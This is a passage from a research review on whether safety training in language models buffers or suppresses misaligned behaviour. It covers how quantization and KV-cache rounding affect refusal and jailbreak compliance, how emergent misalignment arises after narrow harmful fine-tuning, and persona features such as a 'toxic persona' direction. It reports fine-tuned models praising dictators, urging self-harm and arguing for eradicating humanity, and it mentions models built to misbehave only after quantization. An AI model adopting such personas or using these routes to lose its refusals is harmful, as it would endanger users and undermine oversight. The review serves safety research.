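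A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has returned to its pretrained behavior, since a damaged model also gives more wrong answers. The two crudest quantization methods lowered the scores of three different models to between 35.7 and 37.5 percent, well below those of their pretrained versions, and also ruined the models' ability to predict ordinary text.

Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is more helpful here because safety training had made it worse. It was 6.14 for the pretrained Llama and 7.23 for the safety-trained version, so a return to the pretrained state should have lowered it. Instead, it rose to at least 8.29 under every existing quantization method. General damage could be hiding a partial return, but there is no sign of one in these numbers. In the unlearning study, by contrast, the models recovered useful knowledge that training had removed.

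### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) came closest to measuring buffering directly. They took four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights each and moved each model's weights in random directions, by up to half the size of the weights. At each point, they gave the disturbed model 80 harmful requests and checked its replies for the usual refusal phrases.

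Small disturbances hardly changed how often the models refused, but beyond a certain size, refusal collapsed almost at once. Peng and colleagues call the stable region a safety basin. *AsFT* (2025) later defined it formally as the range of random disturbances within which the rate of successful attacks stays below a chosen threshold. Scores on knowledge tests instead declined gradually as the disturbance grew.

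The basin resembles Waddington's valley, but its flat floor and steep edge can appear even if nothing counteracts the disturbance. Suppose each refusal has a margin, a number that must fall below zero before the model complies. The margins for different requests are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and a disturbance of relative size $\alpha$ lowers every margin by $20\alpha$. The model then complies with 0.1 percent of requests at $\alpha = 0.1$, 50 percent at 0.25 and 98 percent at 0.35. The margins fall steadily, but compliance stays near zero and then rises steeply. As with the missing crossvein, we can't tell a buffer from a threshold by the visible outcome alone.

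The basin also describes average behavior on plain harmful requests. Peng and colleagues found that slightly disturbing the weights often made the models safer against jailbreak prompts, which people or programs write to get around a model's refusals. Only four such prompts worked on the undisturbed Llama-2 model, so the evidence is thin. But it makes sense that an attack fitted to a model's exact weights would fail when they change.

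The basin's width in random directions gives little protection against training. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved Llama-2 out of the basin along a direction that random sampling would almost never produce. When the researchers mixed 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones, the model stayed in the basin.

Some of the stability probably comes from pretraining, so attributing the basin to safety training requires the same measurement on the models from before safety training. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) compares pretrained networks with networks that have random weights. Rounding disturbed the weights of both by nearly the same amount, but much less error built up inside the pretrained networks. There, the error that each block added to the activations tended to oppose the error the block had received, and removing this counteraction sharply increased the final error.

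That is a real buffer, and its mechanism is known. It exists before safety training begins, and it protects the model's ability to predict text in general, including harmful text.

### Kaya's matched disturbances

Quantizing a model to 4 bits changes its weights by rounding them. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, asked whether the effect on refusal comes from the particular rounding errors or would follow from any equally large change to the weights. The study covers three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

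Kaya first rounded the models to eight bits to see how much a very small alteration changes their behavior. The 8-bit copies predicted ordinary replies as well as the originals did. But when Kaya supplied the start of a compliant reply, only 7 to 35 percent of the copies' continuations matched the originals' word for word. For 3 to 10 percent of requests, an automated judge classified only one of the two replies as harmful. These differences went in both directions and nearly canceled out, so the copies' overall rates of harmful replies stayed within about 1 percentage point of the originals'. Counting changed answers alone would therefore suggest a safety problem in a copy that is no more harmful overall.

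Four-bit rounding changed the overall rates in two cases, raising one and lowering the other. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2 percent of the time, compared with 18.0 percent for the original. Kaya's own blind labels gave a larger increase, 19 points, though with a wide margin of error. The other two models showed no clear change.

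In the other test, the models answered 400 jailbreak prompts that Kaya had held back from earlier experiments, with no opening words supplied. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of them and the 4-bit copy with 34.8 percent, a fall of 10.3 points before rounding. The two Qwen models showed no significant change. The 4-bit Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. The fall disappeared when Kaya made every reply begin with "Sure, here is", so it depended on how the model began its replies.

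Kaya then built artificial errors to match the real ones. If $W$ is a weight matrix and $E$ its rounding error, the 4-bit copy is $W + E$. Kaya tested $W - E$, which reverses the sign of each error, and copies with half or twice the real error. Three more copies had the real errors shuffled within small groups of weights, and three had Gaussian noise of the same size. The table gives the percentage-point change in harmful or compliant replies.

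| Disturbance | Qwen2.5-3B, reply begun for it | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Real error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six shuffled and Gaussian errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The effect grew almost in proportion to the error, and reversing the error reversed the effect's estimated direction. Neither result with the error reversed is significant alone, but each differs clearly from the result with the real error. The average effect of the random errors was close to zero, although individual ones had effects as large as −7.3 and +6.5 points on Llama.

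### What a release account predicts

Suppose safety training is a delicate layer over a strong disposition to comply. Anything that blurs the layer should then make the model comply more often, and an error and its mirror image should blur it about equally. The shift $s$ that an error causes can be split into a part that reverses with the error and a part that does not:

$$s_{\text{reversing}} = \frac{s(E) - s(-E)}{2}, \qquad s_{\text{constant}} = \frac{s(E) + s(-E)}{2}$$

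If quantization releases suppressed behavior by blurring the weights, part of its effect should stay the same when the quantization error is reversed, and that part should be clearly positive in every model. Based on Kaya's figures, this constant part is +1.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −3.3 points for Llama-3.2-3B, where a negative value means more refusal. The part that reverses with the error is larger in both models, at +4.6 and −7.0 points respectively, so most of each effect depends on which way the error happened to push the weights.

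These results are evidence against the idea that 4-bit rounding generally releases suppressed behavior. A supporter could reply that only some directions in weight space release the hidden disposition, and that Qwen's rounding error happened to point along one of them. That may be true, but without further evidence it only means that some weight changes increase compliance and others reduce it, which would be true of almost any model.

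The results don't support strong buffering either. A buffer should resist small disturbances, but just half of the real quantization error lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, while hardly affecting its ability to predict ordinary replies. Random disturbances preserve the average behavior across many disturbed copies, but individual copies may still change. Blocking Hsp90 in yeast had a similarly mixed effect on individual lines.

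Each case has only six random errors, and their effects differ. The three shuffled errors lowered Llama's compliance by an average of 4.8 points, about half the real effect, while the Gaussian ones raised it by 2.5. Shuffling keeps the errors in the same small groups of weights, so the location of the large errors may matter as well as their exact pattern. Kaya also found that rounding moved the models' activations along the refusal direction, but this happened in copies whose behavior hadn't changed.

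Different 4-bit methods leave different errors, so they may affect refusal differently. AWQ, which uses sample text to choose the rounded values, reproduced most of Qwen's shift but not Llama's. The popular Q4_K_M format shifted neither model. Attackers can also deliberately build models that misbehave only after quantization, while *Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantization step to restore safety.

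### Why audits tend to find less refusal

Many audits report that quantized models refuse less, partly because of how often the models refused before quantization. The drop can look like the release of suppressed behavior, but random errors can produce it without any hidden disposition. Suppose rounding reverses each decision with probability 0.1. A model that complied with 2 of 100 harmful requests would then comply with about 12, a sixfold rise, because nearly all of its decisions were refusals that could be reversed. A model that complied with 45 of 100 would comply with about 46, because the reversals in each direction would nearly cancel.

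Real reversals occur mostly in close decisions. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) found this in a small classifier, where the margin before rounding predicted well which decisions would change. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) found larger safety losses in Korean and Arabic than in English. This may be partly because developers usually do less safety training in languages other than English, so refusals in those languages may already be closer calls.

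Some losses are too large for this explanation. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while the measured quality of ordinary answers stayed the same or improved. The worst cases were two 4-bit copies of Llama-3.2-1B, which lost 62 and 68 points. Of the 11 copies made with AWQ or a related method called GPTQ, nine refused fewer harmful requests, and two of those nine also lost general quality.

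This is the best evidence among the audits for a consistent push toward compliance, but it is hard to interpret without a comparison to matched random errors. The effect also depended heavily on the storage format. The refusal rates of six copies in the Q4_K_M format, which also uses about four bits per weight, changed by less than 3 points according to the judge. Kadadekar also found the refusal direction almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ copy examined, including those that had stopped refusing. AWQ lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by 23 points in Kadadekar's tests but had almost no effect on its response to Kaya's jailbreak prompts. The two audits used different copies and prompts, so these results don't contradict each other.

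### Rounding a model's working memory

A model can stop refusing even if its weights are unchanged. It stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, and operators often quantize this cache, rounding its values to save memory. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested 11 models while leaving the weights at full precision, so the rounding could not have erased any part of safety training.

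Quantizing the cache made each model comply with requests it had previously refused, though the point at which this happened differed between models. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B complied with 90.3 percent of these requests. Mistral-7B complied with 15.2 percent, though its perplexity had risen by only 3 percent. Gemma-2-9B complied with 0.8 percent with a 3-bit cache and 91.8 percent with a 2-bit one.

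Xu and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the size of the grid's steps. If one number in the cache varies over a very wide range, all the others must share its coarse grid, and the numbers that carry refusal may be rounded to the same few points. Giving each number its own grid restored refusal in some models but not others.

Their main measure counts only refusals that become compliance, so it can't show whether a model simply got worse at telling harmful requests from safe ones. Another of their tests can show this because it includes safe requests that sound dangerous. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-9B complied with 54.9 percent of the harmful requests it had previously refused, but its refusals of safe requests also rose, from 2.0 to 85.2 percent. The model had largely lost the ability to distinguish the two, and a suppressed willingness to help would not explain why it refused more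 safe requests.

### Deception at four bits

Most of these audits concern refusal. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, also tested deception, using 300 prompts that invited Qwen3-4B to deceive someone. The model complied with 42.7 percent of them at full precision, 53.7 percent after plain 4-bit rounding, 47.0 percent at 8-bit precision and 45.3 percent with 4-bit AWQ. With 300 prompts, the two smaller increases could easily be chance, but the 11-point increase probably isn't.

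Quantization had a less consistent effect on refusal of harmful requests. The model fulfilled 14.7 percent of them before quantization, 19.0 percent after plain 4-bit rounding, and 11.0 percent after AWQ. On the same benchmark, Kaya found that 4-bit rounding made both Qwen models slightly more compliant and Llama-3.2-3B less compliant.

Incoherent replies can also be mistaken for misbehavior. In a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, plain 4-bit rounding raised the rate of fulfilled harmful requests from 56.7 to 77.6 percent, but the share of replies that got stuck in repetitive loops also rose, from 3 to 42 percent. When asked for a cruel insult, the model rambled about "insinuations". The larger model still followed clear instructions almost as well as it did before quantization, so its rise in deception is harder to dismiss as incoherence.

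Agnihotri and colleagues did not test random errors of matching size, so the rise may depend on the particular rounding error, as Kaya's shifts did. Their test also measures willingness to deceive when a prompt invites it. A model can become more willing to write a misleading message on request without becoming dishonest with the person asking.

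## Does narrow fine-tuning release a misaligned disposition or create one?

A model that has lost its refusals still produces harmful content only when someone asks for it. In emergent misalignment, the model gives harmful answers to ordinary questions. Emergent misalignment is therefore the best place to look for a hidden bad character rather than a hidden willingness to comply.

### The insecure-code experiment

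Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with code that had security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity.

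*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the most informative part of the experiment, a control in which Betley and colleagues kept the vulnerable code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. After fine-tuning on this version, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. One explanation is that the model learns what kind of assistant would insert flaws into someone's program without being asked, and then behaves like that assistant elsewhere.

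The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* points out that the team picked the eight afterwards because they drew interesting behavior. The 6 percent is therefore a better guide to how far the misalignment spread.

If safety training had been holding back a misaligned disposition, a model without safety training should respond differently to narrow fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues also saw signs of emergent misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested two more such models, using unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower the average score was after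 fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code.

| Model | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat version | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, pretrained only | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B, pretrained only | 0.34 | 1.00 |

For each pretrained model, only the second run's result was statistically significant. The pretrained DeepSeek's score fell about half as far as the chat version's, which would make sense if the chat model's score fell partly because it lost training that the pretrained model never had. But a pretrained model probably starts with a lower score, so its score also has less room to fall.

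### GPT-4o without safety training

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI could run a cleaner comparison because they had a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, whose training as an assistant left out refusals and safety-related requests and rewarded it for answering everything. They fine-tuned this model and the ordinary GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects.

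The broad misalignment does not depend on safety training having suppressed anything. If safety training alone had been suppressing a malicious character, the helpful-only model, which lacked that training, should have been malicious from the start, and fine-tuning should have changed it little. But it scored only 7 percent on the misalignment test before fine-tuning, because of a few specific faults such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it was about as misaligned as the safety-trained model.

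Safety training did not buffer the model against this fine-tuning either. The versions with and without safety training ended at about the same level of misalignment, and the safety-trained one presumably started lower, so its misalignment increased at least as much.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that starting behavior matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers, so a model that rarely tries anything malicious is rarely rewarded for it. Safety training may therefore have made the model harder to disturb. However, they compared the last mostly coherent checkpoint of each model, so the amount of training may have differed.

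The helpful-only models are an imperfect control because they were still trained to act as polite, useful assistants, and that training could also suppress a misaligned disposition. Only pretrained models lack this training, and the results from them are mixed.

### Features that resemble characters

Wang and colleagues also looked inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

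$$h \approx \sum_i a_i\, d_i$$

Here $h$ is the model's activation, each $d_i$ is a direction called a feature, and $a_i$ is how active that feature is. For each token, nearly all the $a_i$ are zero. Their dictionary had 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 that had become most active after fine-tuning on bad advice, added each one to the original model's activations, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

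OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls the strongest of these features the "toxic persona" feature. A persona is a consistent character that a model can write as. In ordinary text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as German airmen joking about their raids and a schemer in fan fiction. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

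The feature also became more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, though the misalignment score was still zero. Misbehavior appeared once 25 percent of the health examples, or 75 percent of the code examples, were bad. As with the missing crossvein, a gradual internal change can have no visible effect until it passes a threshold.

Reinforcement learning gives another reason to think that the persona already existed. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written example. The grader rewarded wrong answers about car maintenance but gave the model no examples of how a villain talks. The model must have drawn that from what it had already learned, much as the form of the wing defect in Waddington's experiment had to come from the fly.

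*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice made 17 to 35 percent of their answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on good advice on the same subjects never raised the rate above 0.5 percent. In the misaligned models, features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas became more active, and features for refusal, empathy and being an assistant became less active.

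Adding a single feature to Gemma 3 27B made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with 35 percent after the most effective fine-tuning. But only 25 of the 126 features that the team chose by hand across the four models had any such effect, and how much a feature's activation rose during fine-tuning did not predict how much misalignment adding it caused. A rise in a "deception" feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature causes the misbehavior.

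To find out where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated them. They found passages about fictional villains, stories of domination and control, and cynical opinion pieces. The models' makers have not published the training data, so the search does not prove that the models learned the features from such text.

The team then fine-tuned models on this material. Models trained on human-written pages, recast as answers to questions, gave misaligned answers at most 4.6 percent of the time, and the model that reached that rate also gave incoherent answers nearly a third of the time. Models trained on questions and answers that another model wrote on the same themes gave misaligned answers up to 10.8 percent of the time, with few incoherent ones. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the role of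 assistant rather than teaching a new one.

It is unclear whether the question-and-answer form or the machine-written style made the difference, but machine-written text does not seem essential. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on the chemistry answers that Stack Overflow users had voted down most, and the models became broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on the most popular answers also caused some broad misalignment, which is hard to explain by a bad character in the data.

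Sparse autoencoders are biased toward finding features that existed before fine-tuning. Both studies used dictionaries built from models without the harmful fine-tuning, so the dictionaries can describe a fine-tuned model only in terms of features those models already had. If fine-tuning also creates new features, this method will miss them, as Vetter and colleagues acknowledge.

### An evil direction from early in pretraining

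In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) could directly test when the representation formed, because the makers of OLMo-3-7B published copies of the model from throughout its training. The researchers had each copy write about a character called Alex, whom some prompts described as malicious and others as harmless. They took the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases as an "evil" direction.

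A direction extracted after just 0.22 percent of pretraining still made the finished chat model's answers more evil when added to its activations. The direction changed a good deal as pretraining continued, and the earliest version had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the one at the end of pretraining. But the model had a usable representation of an evil character long before safety training.

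The same study comes close to directly testing buffering. Moskvoretskii and colleagues added the direction at the same relative strength to versions of the model from successive stages of training. The direction had less effect on evil behavior after preference training than before, and the final reinforcement learning stage reduced the effect only slightly further. Preference training therefore seems to have made the model less sensitive to the direction. A proper test would also need random directions and a control model with the same amount of preference training on a neutral subject.

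### Nadaf's persona subspace

Most studies find misaligned directions by examining a model that fine-tuning has already made misaligned, so the fine-tuning might have created them. Nadaf avoids this problem by extracting the directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, before any harmful fine-tuning.

The model first writes a reply under a neutral system prompt. It then processes that reply twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The reply is identical both times, so the difference in activations comes only from the description of the speaker. Nadaf collected these differences in four domains, including code and sports, and kept the four main directions for each domain, which span a small subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space.

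If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two of these subspaces, their overlap is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\lVert U^\top V \rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared entries of $U^\top V$, divided by four. It is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $4/5120$, or 0.0008, for random ones. Across the four domains, the average overlap was 0.51. So the model represents a reckless programmer and a reckless sports adviser in much the same way. This degree of sharing isn't peculiar to recklessness, though. Subspaces that Nadaf built from contrasts in writing style overlapped even more, at 0.80. The shared persona directions were mostly separate from the shared style directions, with an overlap of 0.18.

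Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing the subspace from its activations at every step:

$$h' = h - UU^\top h$$

Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 27.7 percent of the time. The rate was 0.0 percent with the persona subspace removed and 27.5 percent with a random subspace of the same size removed. Nadaf also added the persona directions to the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning. As their strength increased, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and finally 45.4 percent, and nearly all the answers remained coherent. Adding a random direction of the same strength had no effect.

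This is the best evidence that harmful fine-tuning works through something the model already has. But the figure of 0.0 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model also failed to learn the harmful advice. Its score for giving such advice fell from 0.90 to zero, and a model that hasn't learned to be reckless in the training domain has no recklessness to spread to other domains. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the broad misalignment by deleting a small set of weights before fine-tuning. Their result is stronger on this point because the models still learned the narrow behavior.

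The random control is also imperfect. It removed the same number of directions, but probably directions that the model uses less.

The dose experiment mainly shows that the model can act recklessly. Nadaf built the subspace from prompts telling the model that the speaker was reckless, so adding it resembles giving the model that instruction. A model can act recklessly when instructed without tending to do so otherwise. The removal experiment is better evidence in this respect, since nobody told the model to adopt a persona during fine-tuning. But when Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, just 36 percent of the misalignment went away, so the fine-tuned model's misbehavior may also have other causes.

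All of these results come from one 14-billion-parameter model that had already been through assistant and safety training, so they can't show whether the subspace came from pretraining or later training. The evil direction in OLMo-3 makes pretraining a more likely source, though it is a different direction in a different model.

The original control, an educational version of the insecure-code data, also failed at this scale. When Nadaf fine-tuned the same model on Betley and colleagues' data, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and the educational version 4.5 to 8.0 percent. The idea that the model infers bad intent in the code's author rests largely on insecure code causing more misalignment than the educational version, and here it caused slightly less.

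### Predicting which answers will go bad

If a model's misbehavior after harmful fine-tuning depends on what it had already learned, its activations before the fine-tuning should help predict that misbehavior. Zhang and colleagues recorded two Qwen models' activations on hundreds of test questions, then fine-tuned the models on harmful data. A simple statistical model given the earlier activations predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation across questions in how harmful the answers became. Activations from the pretrained versions predicted this variation as well as those from the chat models.

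But the prediction may depend heavily on differences between the questions. A request for money-making ideas gives a model more opportunity to suggest crimes than a request to translate a menu, and any competent model represents the two differently. The activations could therefore predict the outcome even if fine-tuning had created the bad tendency from scratch.

Li and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by using only questions that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. They measured each question's distance from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model tended to give more evil answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

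Misbehavior after fine-tuning depended strongly on how closely a question resembled the training data, so it looks more like learned behavior that spreads to similar questions than a complete switch of character. When Li and colleagues used a prompt to make a model act evil, this resemblance made no difference. The strength of the misbehavior after fine-tuning also depended on the format of the training data. Format changes, such as rewriting bad medical advice as computer code or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent.

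It is also unclear whether different harmful datasets recruit the same persona. Nadaf compared models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice and found that their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three of the five highest-ranked attention heads (components that move information between tokens) were in the same places in every fine-tuned model. But Li and colleagues found such agreement only among datasets of similar form. The cosine similarity between misaligned directions was 0.77 for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

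These results are evidence against the model having a single evil persona that any bad data will release. They are compatible with a looser version of the persona account, in which the model has many partial characters and the fine-tuning data determines which ones it draws on.

### Is it just lost safety training?

Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away the model's earlier alignment and returns it to how it behaved after pretraining, without creating anything new. This is the simplest form of the canalization account.

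Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the chat model, and the chat model after fine-tuning on insecure code. The pretrained and insecure-code versions gave similar probabilities to a reply that expressed a wish to kill dangerous humans, while the chat model gave it a much lower probability. When the reply began "I wish I could", the chat model strongly favored words such as "help". The other two versions spread their predictions over more words, including "control" and "erase".

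That wider spread is a problem for the argument because a model that is less certain about the next word gives a higher probability to almost any unusual sentence, malicious or not. The test needs a control sentence that is just as unexpected but harmless, such as a wish to juggle.

Giordani also compared the weight changes that training examples would produce. Insecure and educational examples contain the same code, but their changes often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. However, he subtracted the average before comparing them, which would itself create some opposition if he used one average for both sets. For example, subtracting the common average of 6 from two groups of numbers centered on 5 and 7 leaves them centered on −1 and +1. Nadaf measured how the first training step on each dataset affected the model's preference for misaligned answers. The two effects were nearly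 the same. Across test questions, their correlation was 0.99, and the difference between them was about 7 percent as large as the effect they shared.

The erosion account also doesn't explain other results well. If fine-tuning returned a model to its pretrained state, the fine-tuned and pretrained models should misbehave on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues found that the two models' scores on individual questions had a correlation of only about 0.3, and their average scores usually differed too. Erosion also can't explain why the helpful-only GPT-4o became so much worse, since it had no safety training to lose.

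*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* offers some support for erosion. Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment when fine-tuned on insecure code (correlation −0.60), and the pattern held after controlling for model size. But the researchers note that these models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Models that start with high alignment scores also have more room to fall.

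### How robust is the effect?

Most of these experiments use LoRA. For a weight matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the addition that LoRA trains is

$$\Delta W = BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank. With $d = 5{,}000$ and $r = 32$, LoRA trains 320,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a report from the research organization FAR AI, Cundy (2025) suggests that this restriction causes the misalignment. A small update has little room to build a new coding habit, so it can most easily produce insecure code by strengthening a persona that would write it. A very small update can't even strengthen the persona, and a very large one can learn the habit without doing so, so misalignment should be highest at intermediate ranks. Cundy tested 18 ranks from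 2 to 512, with three runs each, and found that misalignment peaked near rank 50.

The peak is not very convincing. Only about 2 percent of answers were misaligned, most of the effect came from two questions, and misalignment did not disappear at the highest ranks. Cundy also had to store the model with fewer bits for ranks above 192. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) produced broad misalignment with a rank of only 1, using risky financial advice. Cundy's explanation also depends on the model already having a misaligned persona, so it explains why fine-tuning strengthens that persona and is not an alternative to retention.

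Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* confirmed it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models became misaligned in both runs. The models that did become misaligned did so late, having learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task by the last saved version that was still aligned. Both consistently misaligned models had more than 200 billion weights, which suggested that only very large models were vulnerable.

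The choice of dataset explains much of this. Vetter and colleagues found that insecure code causes only weak misalignment in most open models, while bad advice reliably affects models a tenth of that size. Misaligned answers appear late in training, but the underlying change may start earlier. In Nadaf's runs, the first training step already predicted which questions would later shift most toward misaligned answers, although training on the educational data also produced most of that shift.

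Rao and colleagues raise a separate doubt about how easily the effect reverses. OpenAI's researchers had restored GPT-4o to almost perfect behavior with about 120 examples of secure code, which might suggest that its good character was still intact. In Qwen2.5-14B, Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 examples of safe financial advice removed the misalignment and seemed to make the model immune to a second round of bad advice. But their safe answers were much longer than their risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and so did the immunity.

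Nadaf points out that the length problem was in their own safe answers, so it doesn't explain away the original misalignment, which they reproduced. But it does make a quick recovery poor evidence of a hidden good character unless the new examples match the old ones in length and form.

### What a single rate conceals

Nearly all these studies sum up a model's misalignment in one number, usually the share of bad answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to see what that number leaves out. It has 3,202 test items on eight kinds of misbehavior: deception, discrimination, sycophancy, hallucination, abuse, hostility to humanity, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, or similar weapons. It excludes items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. For 12 of its 13 harmful fine-tuning datasets, it includes a control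 model fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers.

If a behavior occurs at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, the benchmark reports

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. A rise from 10 to 28 percent gives 0.2.

The team fine-tuned eight open models on each of the 13 datasets, producing 104 models. Among these, 1,317 pairs had identical rates of misaligned answers to the eight questions. In 68 percent of those pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehavior. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Training on one set of wrong mathematics answers also produced no misaligned answers to them but raised deception by 0.31.

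The single rate is somewhat useful, since its correlation with the average change across all eight behaviors was 0.84. It tracked hostility to humanity and abuse well but deception badly. So the eight questions seem to detect models that sound like one recognizable kind of villain, and a model that becomes more deceptive without sounding like one can pass them.

These differences are in kind, which suggests that harmful fine-tuning does not release one hidden character. If it did, the affected models should differ mainly in how strongly they showed that character. Wang and colleagues also found differences in kind in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code led to more talk of control and privacy violations, and training on bad advice led to more harmful recommendations.

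The models also changed by very different amounts, with no clear relation to size. The average change was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The second figure doesn't necessarily mean that Qwen3.8-27B is strongly canalized. Domingues and colleagues suspect that LoRA had less effect on it because its unusual architecture leaves many of its components outside LoRA's reach. A smaller response to a disturbance is evidence of buffering only if the disturbance was equally large inside both models. Each combination also had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Some changes may also reflect lost knowledge rather than a change in character, because a model that has lost knowledge will hallucinate more.

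### Representing a villain and acting as one

A model that can write a convincing murderer in a story must be able to represent one. It needs the same knowledge to recognize a threat or to explain why a character's plan is cruel. The experiments on OLMo-3 and on Nadaf's Qwen model show that this ability exists before harmful fine-tuning, and in OLMo-3 long before safety training. Safety training doesn't remove the ability, and removing it would make the model worse.

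A tendency to answer ordinary questions as that character is a separate matter, and there is little sign of it before fine-tuning. Nadaf's original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. The helpful-only GPT-4o had specific faults but showed no general pattern of malicious answers. A pretrained model continues a saint's speech as readily as a villain's, so it has no settled character for safety training to suppress.

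The most plausible account is therefore a mixture of the two. Fine-tuning on bad examples creates the misaligned tendency by connecting the assistant role to characters the model could already represent. This explains why a few thousand examples about code or cars can change answers about politics and marriage. It also explains why the result depends on the form and subject of the examples, which it would not if fine-tuning only released a disposition that was already complete.

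The claim that the model was disposed to become a villain is substantial only if it became one more easily than it would have become something else. Suppose someone fine-tuned the same model on 6,000 weather forecasts in the style of a cheerful pirate, and it then gave legal advice as a pirate too. That would suggest the spread of bad character was an ordinary case of a model generalizing from a narrow role, which could be explained without any special pressure toward evil.

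A more direct control would be a model pretrained on text with few or no villains. If this model needed many more bad fine-tuning examples than an ordinary model before its misbehavior spread, the difference would measure how much the villains retained from pretraining contribute. Vetter and colleagues considered adding or filtering such text during pretraining but lacked the computing resources.

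## Can corrective training leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts?

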